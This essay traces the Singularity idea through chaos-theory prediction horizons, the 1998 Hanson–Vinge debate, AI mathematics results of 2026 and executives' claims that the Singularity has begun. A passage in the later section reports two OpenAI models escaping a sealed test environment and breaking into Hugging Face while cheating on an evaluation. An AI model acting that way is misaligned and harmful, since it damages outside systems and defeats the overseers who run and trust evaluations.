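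People preparing for advanced AI could manage with much less detail about the future than a novelist, who needs motives, scenes and dialogue. Knowing whether humans are likely to survive would help them a great deal, even if they had no idea what the machines would talk about.

### Three different claims

People who call the future beyond the Singularity incomprehensible may mean that nobody can forecast it, that nobody can understand the minds that will bring it about, or that change will come too fast for people to absorb. A 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, also quoted in the dictionary, illustrates the third meaning. It describes the Singularity as the time when the effort to keep up with technology "will overwhelm us".

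A future can be hard to predict, hard to understand, or too fast to keep up with, and any of these can be true without the others. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere, but they can't say whether it will rain on a given day three months from now. A dog can predict when its owner will come home without understanding what a job is. An accountant might foresee most new tax rules and be capable of understanding them all, yet have no time to read them. The remedies differ too. Better data may improve a forecast, but someone who lacks the right concepts needs an explanation, and someone who has fallen behind needs more time or help.

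### The prediction horizon

The claim about forecasting has an exact version in chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. *Dynamical Models of Stock Prices Based on Technical Trading Rules Part II* (2014), which applies the theory to share prices, uses the standard formula: an error that starts at δ grows to about δe^(λt) after a time t. The constant λ (lambda), called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon, the time ahead beyond which forecasts are no better than guesses:

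T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose λ is 0.5 a year and the forecaster can tolerate an error 100 times as large as the initial one. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, and dividing it by λ gives a horizon of about 9.2 years. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the initial data would add only 4.6 years. Doubling λ would shorten the original horizon to 4.6 years.

An invented market shows how this happens. Suppose that producers of some good respond to last year's prices, so that a very high output one year leads to a very low one the next. Output, measured as a share of the most they could make, follows this rule:

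next year's output = 4 × output × (1 − output)

Here λ is 0.69 a year, so errors double every year on average. Two forecasters know the rule, but one puts this year's output at 0.300 and the other at 0.301.

| Year | Forecast starting from 0.300 | Forecast starting from 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
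| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |

If the largest tolerable error is 0.1, the formula gives a horizon of 6.6 years. This fits the forecasts, which differ by more than 0.1 from year 7 onward. By year 8, one forecaster expects output to halve while the other expects it to fall only slightly, even though neither has misunderstood the market.

Hamacher applied this idea to technology markets in 2006, in response to the growth models of Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil. According to Sandberg, Hamacher objected that those models treat the economy as a single unit and leave out competition, coordination problems and resource allocation. Hamacher used a "cobweb" model, in which the quantity on sale sets the price and the price sets the next quantity. Depending on the shapes of supply and demand, such a market can settle, repeat a cycle or become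 chaotic. When Hamacher adjusted the model to simulate new products replacing old ones, a prediction horizon became more likely.

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, reach a similar result with a network of technologies. In their model, the growth of each technology enlarges the market for related ones, and companies invest more when a product sells well. The network settles if investment is low and the links are weak, but increasing either far enough produces irregular booms and busts. Two runs with almost identical starting conditions soon diverged. Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's numbers for illustration, so the result does not give a horizon in years. The patent studies they cite, which found signs of chaos in semiconductors, software and biotechnology, are more direct evidence about real industries.

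These results give Vinge only limited support. A prediction horizon also exists when change is slow, and it moves forward as time passes, so someone who can see nine years ahead in 2026 will still be able to see nine years ahead in 2030. Faster change would raise λ and shorten the horizon, but if everything in the economy ran twice as fast, the shorter horizon would cover as many product generations as before. Chaos also limits forecasts of details more than forecasts of averages. Nobody can predict the weather in London on a given day next July, but the month will almost certainly be warmer than January.

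The formula also applies only if the rules of the system stay the same. Vinge was more concerned that the rules would change, and he chose the word "singularity" to suggest this. A forecaster using the old model would then be wrong even with perfect data, and the size of λ cannot be used to predict this failure.

### The debate of 1998

By 1998 the Singularity had been the subject of thousands of conversations, but few stayed on one point long enough to examine it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes Hanson's attempt to hold a more focused discussion. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the email list of the Extropians, Max More's movement. A transhumanist anthology later reprinted comments by eight of the participants under the same title (Brin, Broderick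 and colleagues, 2013).

Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. Most of these commentators accepted that this was possible, and they most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Bostrom treated unpredictability separately from vertical progress and superintelligence, and was not at all sure that it would hold even if the other two did. Total unpredictability would mean that people cannot know anything about the world after the Singularity, which is a much stronger claim than that they don't know anything about it yet. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they could not tell whether any action would help or harm. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* offers the partial answer that people can expect profound changes without knowing what they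 will be. That may be a reason to take the matter seriously, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two plans. To do that, people need to predict at least which plan makes a good outcome more likely.

Bostrom himself predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if there were several competing superintelligences, economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. He also suggested that the future would depend mainly on the values of whoever controls the technology. People will build the first superintelligence and can influence its values, so a forecaster could list the values that its builders might plausibly hold and work out what sort of world each would lead to. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis", because once events were on the track set by particular values, they would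 follow it to the end.

The hypothesis requires that the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom allowed for accidents but treated them as serious mistakes. In 2026, however, nobody has a reliable way to avoid them. He also admitted that knowing a superintelligence's values is different from knowing their consequences. Someone might be sure that it wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible and still have no idea how it would arrange matter to get it, or what such a life would feel like.

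Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, argued that predicting something only requires giving some outcomes a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude. If relativity is right, even a superintelligence cannot send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. People may therefore be able to discover many more limits on future technology before inventing it. Nielsen was less confident about predicting social, political and economic institutions, which are hard enough to forecast today and are what most people would want to know about.

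### Goldfish, butterflies and language

Vinge compared humans trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that the comparison treats intelligence as a ladder on which each creature is baffled by anything much higher up. Goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans have general language, which lets them describe and reason about things far outside their experience, and theories of logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems of this kind from more limited ones. Hanson therefore expected people to understand a good deal about many kinds of mind, including some much more capable than their own. If this required new concepts, he saw little reason why someone could not explain them to us. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities" rather than stopping at a wall.

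Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, made a stronger version of the argument. A universal computer can carry out any calculation another computer can, given enough time and memory. If people can work as universal computers, they differ from a superintelligence as an old computer differs from a new one, and they can in principle understand anything it understands.

A person who could in principle follow a computer's calculation may be unable to do so in practice. A processor might perform a billion simple steps in a second. A person working through them by hand at one per second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years, and even then might not see what the calculation was for. Sullivan conceded that some ideas might be too big for human memory. If a person has to hold the parts of an idea in mind together to understand it, time and patience may not be enough.

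Hanson's argument is also stronger when people have a willing teacher. He used the example of quantum computers, saying that people had learned a great deal about them after a few years of serious thought. But they were learning from one another, at a human pace, and wanted to be understood. A superintelligence might be able to explain itself but not want to. It might also give an explanation that people found satisfying but could not check.

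The programmer Hal Finney used a comparison of humans with insects to point out that partial understanding can be useful (Finney, 1998). A butterfly understands nothing about human life, but it flies away from large animals. This amounts to a correct prediction about people, who sometimes catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with humans. Likewise, people might be able to predict a few things they need to know about posthumans without understanding any posthuman thoughts. Finney's examples could also support a gloomier conclusion, because avoiding large animals doesn't protect a butterfly from motorways or pesticides, which serve human purposes unrelated to butterflies.

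Alexander Chislenko, a futurist interested in networks of software agents, thought that whether the future is incomprehensible depends on the observer. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that keeps receding. He thought the development of civilisation had already become unpredictable for most people, but that large research organisations might come to understand it better than anyone had before. In *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1997) had argued that if the Singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it does not happen for someone who finds a way to make a meaningful prediction, even if computing power explodes and progress becomes enormously faster.

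### What Vinge gave up

Vinge replied with a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He acknowledged that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, and he had come to find that view more plausible over the previous five or ten years. A superhuman mind might coordinate vast amounts of information below the level of awareness, while the part that made decisions was no deeper than a person. From outside, it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

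This was a partial retreat. Vinge added that his intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he also wrote that if the transition to superhuman intelligence was gradual, speculating about what such minds would be like would be "a matter of life and death". He thereby conceded Bostrom's practical point, since such speculation could save lives only if some of it had a chance of being right.

Hanson was mostly satisfied, and on 7 September he wrote to the list that the remaining disagreement was about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of further progress. Vinge was suggesting that a change of that size could take a few years, and Hanson wanted to see an argument for it. On 16 September Vinge restated his position that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another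 few years, and that it would make progress less understandable. He added that this did not specify what the world would be like afterwards. Hanson gave up, answering "O.K. Uncle". As far as he could see, Vinge's concept of the Singularity now amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Hanson's summary is harsh but largely fair. The claim that nothing can be known did not hold up in the debate, and hardly anyone had defended it. Eliezer Yudkowsky came closest to doing so. He argued that evolution, the large-scale laws of physics and the game theory of mortal beings would all stop being useful guides, and that any argument about life after the Singularity had to be one that a person could program into a machine with no human assumptions. The milder claim, that the future will be "qualitatively less understandable", is plausible but hard to test, because there is no unit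 for measuring how understandable something is. Nuclear physics might have seemed qualitatively less understandable than steam engines to someone in 1850.

The debate also left the question of speed open. Finney suggested that laboratories might start producing new ideas far faster than society could use them, causing a "social shear" between people who pushed ahead and people who held back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice. Sullivan added that people had long ago stopped understanding everything they made. He had heard that no single person fully understood a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. However, each part of those products has someone who understands it, and the engineers can consult one another. If AI designed the parts as well, a company could have a working aeroplane with parts that nobody understood.

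### Knowing who will win

Ten years after the debate, Yudkowsky offered a more useful way to think about superior minds, describing a strange balance between "the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2019, *Unpredictability of AI*). For example, a beginner playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, cannot tell where it will move. A beginner who could always tell could play just as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. But the beginner can still be almost certain that Deep Blue will win.

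The rating system that chess players use makes this kind of forecast. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings, tactics or any particular move. It also shows how a strong player differs from a random one. Someone who picks moves by rolling dice is just as hard to predict move by move, but will lose. A strong player's surprises are unpredictable in detail and all push the game the same way.

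Yampolskiy tries to prove that people cannot predict exactly what a superintelligence will do. He argues that if a person could accurately predict all its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. The argument is sound if the person can predict the decisions as quickly as the machine makes them. But it rules out only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance. He also cites work on computer simulations made of simple cells, in which there is no shortcut for predicting individual cells but large blocks can behave predictably.

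People could sometimes make predictions about a superintelligence without knowing what it wanted. Yampolskiy quotes a discussion of a giant alien machine. Someone who found superconducting cables in it could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Energy and materials are useful for almost any goal, so people could reasonably guess that a superintelligence would try to obtain them.

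Chess is also easier to predict because its rules are fixed and everyone knows that Deep Blue's goal is checkmate. If nobody knows a superintelligence's goals, being confident that it will achieve them is little help in predicting what will happen. It might also use facts that people have not discovered. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated twentieth-century methods, even though ordinary humans developed them. The scope for such surprises depends on the field. Chemists know enough to be confident that no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions, but nobody knows human psychology well enough to rule out new ways of persuading people.

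Kurzweil takes a position between Vinge's and Hanson's. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a forum post about safe AI, notes that *The Singularity Is Near* comes close to Vinge on the difficulty of prediction. Kurzweil does compare the Singularity to an event horizon, but he draws a more hopeful conclusion. Physicists have learned a lot about the inside of black holes without going there, and he thinks people today can likewise reach meaningful conclusions about what lies beyond the Singularity. This comparison overstates how much futurists can know, because physicists can apply general relativity, which they have tested many times outside black holes, to the inside, while nobody has a tested theory of what highly intelligent minds do. Kurzweil's trend in computing power at best forecasts how much such minds could calculate, and it gives little idea of what they would choose to calculate.

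### Mathematics in 2026

AI systems now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, so mathematics offers an early test of whether people can understand the work of minds that surpass them. Mathematicians can know that a theorem is true without following the proof. They can also follow every step of a proof without grasping its ideas well enough to use them elsewhere. This gap between knowing and understanding is older than modern AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand. Mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many felt they had learned little about why it was true.

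Proof checkers let people know that a theorem is true before anyone has understood the proof. A mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, even if nobody has read the proof. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, since the program would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

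On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the result is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) covers the proof's reception in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. According to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee also objected that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. The experts had to recognise where the ideas came from to make that objection, so within about five weeks of the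 proof's release at least a few people could place it within mathematics they already knew.

Anthropic's result of 2 December, on the invariant subspace problem, is easier to take in, at least in length. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had long asked whether, in the infinite-dimensional spaces used in quantum mechanics, every bounded linear operator similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that a five-page paper signed by Claude proves the answer is no, by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer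 proof checkers.

The five pages, which nobody had managed to write in decades, illustrate Yudkowsky's balance well. No one could have predicted the construction, but specialists can read it and see that it works. This counts against the strong version of Vinge's claim, that the products of a superior mind would mean as little to people as a book means to a goldfish. It is weaker evidence that people could understand the mind itself, because the paper does not show how the model came upon the idea, and a mathematician who can follow the construction may still be unable to find the next one.

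Sometimes people can build on an AI's idea as well. An AI's proof of Erdős problem 1196, a question posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, gives numbers weights that seem arbitrary at first. The weight of a number is the logarithm of p if the number is a power of a single prime p, and zero otherwise. The weights of a number's divisors then add up to the number's logarithm. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute ln 2, ln 3 and ln 2, which add up to ln 12. This restates the fact that every number splits into primes in only one way. The mathematician Terence Tao had long suspected that number theorists use probability in needlessly complicated ways. The trick may help to simplify the general theory, in which case the AI will have improved human understanding as well as settled a question.

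The pace of such work causes more trouble than its strangeness. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027 it therefore requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, discusses a related proposal by a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them.

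The committee's rules assume that the authors can understand these papers if they make the effort, so it treats the problem as one of time and incentives. Its video requirement might not work for long, because an author could also use AI to prepare a fluent explanation. Even if every author understood every paper, other researchers would still have to keep up. Suppose that the number of new results grows by 10 per cent a year, while the number that people have time to study grows by 2 per cent. If they can study all the results at the start, after 20 years they will be able to study less than a quarter of each year's results, even though they will be learning more than ever. The share falls steadily rather than collapsing at a particular date.

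Mathematics is also the field where falling behind does the least harm, because a proof checker can verify results before people understand them. An AI's advice on monetary policy or military strategy can't be checked this way. To judge it, people would have to follow the reasoning, rely on the system's past record, or wait for the outcome.

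## How the idea spread, and who says the Singularity has begun

In the 1990s, most of the people who argued about the Singularity were science fiction writers, members of a few email lists, or both. By 2026, the heads of technology companies were saying on podcasts that it had begun. The idea changed each time a new group took it up, so people who disagree about whether the Singularity has begun often mean different things by it.

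### From fiction to a movement

*The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* describes several ways novelists have written about minds that no writer could imagine. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters skip over the Singularity in suspended animation. Charles Stross set *Singularity Sky* (2003) well after the event, and in his *Accelerando* (2005) characters who are still recognisably human watch from outside as machines rebuild the solar system. Such books made the Singularity familiar as a setting without needing to argue that it would happen. Critics got their favourite phrase from a character in Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), who calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the moment when, in some Christian beliefs, God takes the faithful up to heaven.

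The Extropians, whose mailing list hosted the 1998 debate, hoped for the Singularity. One of them, Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in it. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring the Singularity about. That is a bigger commitment than Vinge's, since he had written mainly about an event he thought nobody could prevent.

In 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles* and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to reach superintelligence as soon as possible. Within about eight months he began to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and turned to how to design one that would be. Good and Vinge had both worried about control, but Yudkowsky made it a research programme backed by an institute. His followers now saw hurrying towards the Singularity as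 a mistake.

From 2006 the institute held yearly conferences called Singularity Summits, with help from Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. At the 2010 summit Thiel met Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind, and he became one of its first investors. Kurzweil also helped to found Singularity University in 2008, as Fortune (2017) notes. It opened the next year at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley and ran courses on fast-improving technologies, mostly for entrepreneurs and executives. In late 2012 the institute, the group most worried about an intelligence explosion, sold the summits to Singularity University, whose people were mostly looking forward to the Singularity. The institute soon dropped the word "Singularity" from its own name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

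### Philosophers, forecasters and a new word

Academics paid little attention at first. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote, in a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, that most AI researchers in universities and industry were "deeply skeptical" of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* was an exception and published much of Modis's work, so the debate there was largely about which curve fitted the data.

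Academics turned the Singularity from a prophecy into a set of claims, each of which could be wrong independently of the others. Chalmers gave philosophers numbered premises to dispute, and in 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium of 26 contributions on his paper, including one by Kurzweil. The volume *Singularity Hypotheses* appeared at about the same time. In it, Eden and colleagues introduced the Singularity as an event or phase that might change civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the century. The book also included work by opponents such as Modis.

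Some philosophers thought the Singularity didn't deserve this much attention. Daniel Dennett, who took part in the symposium, later compared it to an urban legend, writing that it combines some scientific plausibility with a punch line that makes people shudder. He added that famous converts such as Musk, Stephen Hawking and Chalmers make it harder to dismiss. This may explain why the story spreads, but it gives no reason to reject Chalmers's premises.

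Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached many more people than any of these. Its title names a kind of mind instead of an event, so readers could worry about superintelligence without accepting a law of accelerating progress or a predicted date. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the book became a bestseller even though it was dense. Altman, Musk, Thiel and Bill Gates endorsed it.

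Bostrom rejected the arguments that Vinge and Kurzweil had used for their dates and relied on surveys of experts, whose combined median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys reintroduced the old expectations in a more respectable form. Only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, where believers were probably overrepresented. One group surveyed, the hundred most cited AI researchers, had no connection with those conferences, and the 29 who replied gave a median of 2050. The choice of conferences may therefore have made the combined date about ten years earlier. The effect of the low response rate is harder to estimate, because researchers who thought the question silly had little reason to answer it.

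### What became of the forecasts

People have attached dates to the idea since Good. Adams and von Foerster calculated theirs from formulas, but most of the dates below are personal judgements. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task people can. Musk's forecasts are as reported by Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site that has been critical of him.

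| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | The technological means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, that is, by 2023 | No such intelligence by 2023, though the means are harder to judge |
| Vinge, 1993 | The Singularity not before 2005 or after 2030 | Right about 2005, with four years left |
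| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Experts surveyed for *Superintelligence*, 2012–13 | An even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 | Open |
| Musk, 2024 | AGI by 2025 | Missed, and moved to 2026 |

Kurzweil has stuck to his dates longer than most forecasters. In an interview with the radio programme Science Friday, he stood by 2045 and said that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. In this test, a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that require two-hour interviews. But *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human ...". This is a stronger prediction, since a machine might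 pass the test and still be unable to run a hospital ward.

People have scored Kurzweil's forecasts very differently. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. The bet is the better test because both sides agreed on the rules in advance.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is more extreme. He expects that people will by then have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. If the gain began in 2029, intelligence would have to double about every six and a half months for 16 years. Under his own fitted formula, computing power per dollar rises only about two-millionfold over the same period. Extra spending or better software would have to supply the remaining factor of 500, and even then the forecast assumes that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power.

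### Claims that it has begun

The word "singularity" became popular again in Silicon Valley after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and by June 2023 it was "having a new moment", according to Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023). The people using the word now ran companies that were trying to build the machines that would bring the Singularity about, and some of them began to say it was already happening.

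Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He meant that the industry already had the hardest scientific insights behind it and that AI tools were helping researchers build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI rewriting its own code without help. He expected life in the 2030s to remain familiar in the ways that matter most, because people quickly take each new wonder for granted. The year's results in mathematics support his forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of "novel insights".

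The essay's two main images contradict each other. An event horizon is a boundary at a definite place, but Altman also describes progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and no date on such a curve could mark the crossing of a boundary.

In January 2026 Musk said that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was its year. According to LaPresse (2026), he explained this on a podcast in the week his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, calling the Singularity "a point of no return" and citing exponential improvement in algorithms, chips and data. On 31 January he wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity". According to Fortune (2026), he was responding to a post about Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents posted messages to one another, including complaints about their owners. He added that humanity was using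 much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, which has always been true.

In July two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about this and other advances, and added that AI was already superhuman at many things. Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" in a podcast released on 25 July, but gave no test for deciding whether it had begun. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it, and that he now felt the moment had come.

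On 6 December Altman told another podcast that people in San Francisco were right to think "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). He was talking about discovery. He said current models could already find new things, and the next generation, given enough computing power and data from its own results, would invent things that had been impossible to invent before, perhaps video games, chips or even space elevators. He thought the order of these inventions would be very unpredictable but the trend certain. In an edited Chinese translation of the interview, which 凤凰网 published as *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), Altman also said that the strangest part of living through this period was how odd his sense of time had become, and that his intuitions about what OpenAI's latest internal models could do were often wrong.

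Altman probably uses the word "Singularity" loosely, sometimes for AI that helps with research and sometimes for the inventions he expects to follow. Taken literally, his statements move backwards, from past the event horizon in 2025 to inside the Singularity in July 2026 and then to its eve in December. Other heads of AI companies have been more careful. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Hassabis, who put humanity in "the foothills of the singularity", and notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential".

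The table compares the statements with the three main claims in Sandberg's classification and shows what would follow if each statement were true.

| Statement | Accelerating change | Intelligence explosion | Failure of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Yes | Only an early form | No, he expected change to feel manageable |
| Musk, early January 2026 | Yes | Asserted, without a test | Suggested by his comparison with an event horizon |
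| Musk, 31 January 2026 | No | No | No |
| Musk, July 2026 | Not addressed | Partly, since "many things" falls short of nearly all | Not addressed |
| Altman, July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Altman, December 2026 | Yes | Still to come | Partly, for the order of inventions |

Acceleration is the easiest of the three to satisfy, and by Kurzweil's account it began before humans existed. A claim that the Singularity has begun must therefore rest on something that was absent ten years ago. The best candidate is AI that measurably speeds up AI research, and METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence of that than any of the announcements. But Axios points out that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure.

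### The replies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had said what they meant by "Singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he went through the possible meanings and found that none applied. People have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil's version requires. Technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off, and the Hugging Face attack happened in a test that OpenAI had launched without its ordinary safeguards. Marcus also listed ten tasks that Good's machine, which surpasses everyone at everything, should be able to do, and counted at most two that current AI could do.

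His count dates from the summer. The proofs that followed in the autumn are relevant to at least one of the ten tasks, turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Even with a few more successes, the systems would fall well short of Good's definition. Marcus's argument is weaker when he cites companies that rehired staff after replacing them with AI. Those cases are evidence of how useful AI products are, and none of the standard definitions involves employment.

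Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology and business, make a more technical case in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). A language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from it. A smarter model requires another training run, which people start and supply with chips, energy and data. Riemer and Peter conclude that today's AI cannot make itself smarter.

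The conclusion is right about a single model, but Good's machine only had to design a better machine. A fixed model can help do that, just as an engineer can design a faster computer without thinking any faster. The stronger part of the objection is that people start and direct the training runs. Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that AI could "surpass" humans, because they see no single scale of intelligence on which to rank both. This counts against most announcements of the Singularity, including Musk's, but Chalmers's argument doesn't need such a scale if greater ability at AI research leads to further gains in that ability.

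Brian Jackson, an analyst who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, used a different test. He would expect an AI in the Singularity to set its own goals and keep itself going, but the Hugging Face models pursued a task people had given them until OpenAI shut them down. This is a reasonable test of whether AI has become independent, but Good would not have used it, because his ultraintelligent machine might be docile and still start an intelligence explosion.

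Bostrom was less dismissive. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as seeing the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in systems that still cannot learn continually. He compared using them to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. He also observed that someone falling into a large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the event horizon. By that comparison, Altman could be right that we have passed a boundary even though life still feels normal. But nobody could report crossing a boundary that nobody can notice. If Altman believes, as he said in December, that companies can still agree on limits to self-improvement, he presumably thinks the course of events can still be changed.

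### Why people believe it

Other critics study the believers rather than the technology. Fisher and Severini argue that experts who know the same technical facts disagree about AI because they see history differently. Anyone who expects AGI to transform society must believe that intelligence need not be biological, that very long stretches of history are a good guide to the future, and that innovation will keep overcoming obstacles. Fisher and Severini think none of these beliefs can be proved scientifically. They note that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own fears partly to being "mildly depressed".

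This describes Kurzweil's dispute with Modis well, as no amount of data on chips would end it, but it fits the newer debate less closely. When Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, outsiders had little data on whether AI was speeding up AI research. Evaluators have since begun to measure this, so part of the question about innovation and obstacles can now be studied empirically.

Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. Companies and states that think AGI is coming anyway have a reason to hurry to get it first, and their hurrying brings it closer. Money is moving in that direction. Axios reports that a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to found a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. These examples don't show that belief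 in inevitability is driving the investment, because investors may be responding to better results. A race also can't produce AGI if AGI is impossible, but if it is possible, a race can leave less time to make it safe.

Commentators saw the same mechanism in *The Gentle Singularity*. James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, wrote that presenting superintelligence as inevitable but gradual makes it feel "digestible" and weakens resistance. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to reassure people when the default outcome was "for everything to be not fine".

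The religious reading is older. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which the present world is badly flawed, a new one is coming, and the faithful will enter it in purified bodies. In the writers' version, people enter the new world as software. Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen* describes a believer who expected potato chips to bring "sublime ecstasy" once technology had heightened people's senses. Kurzweil has sometimes encouraged the comparison with religion. He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, and he has called the Singularity humanity's destiny.

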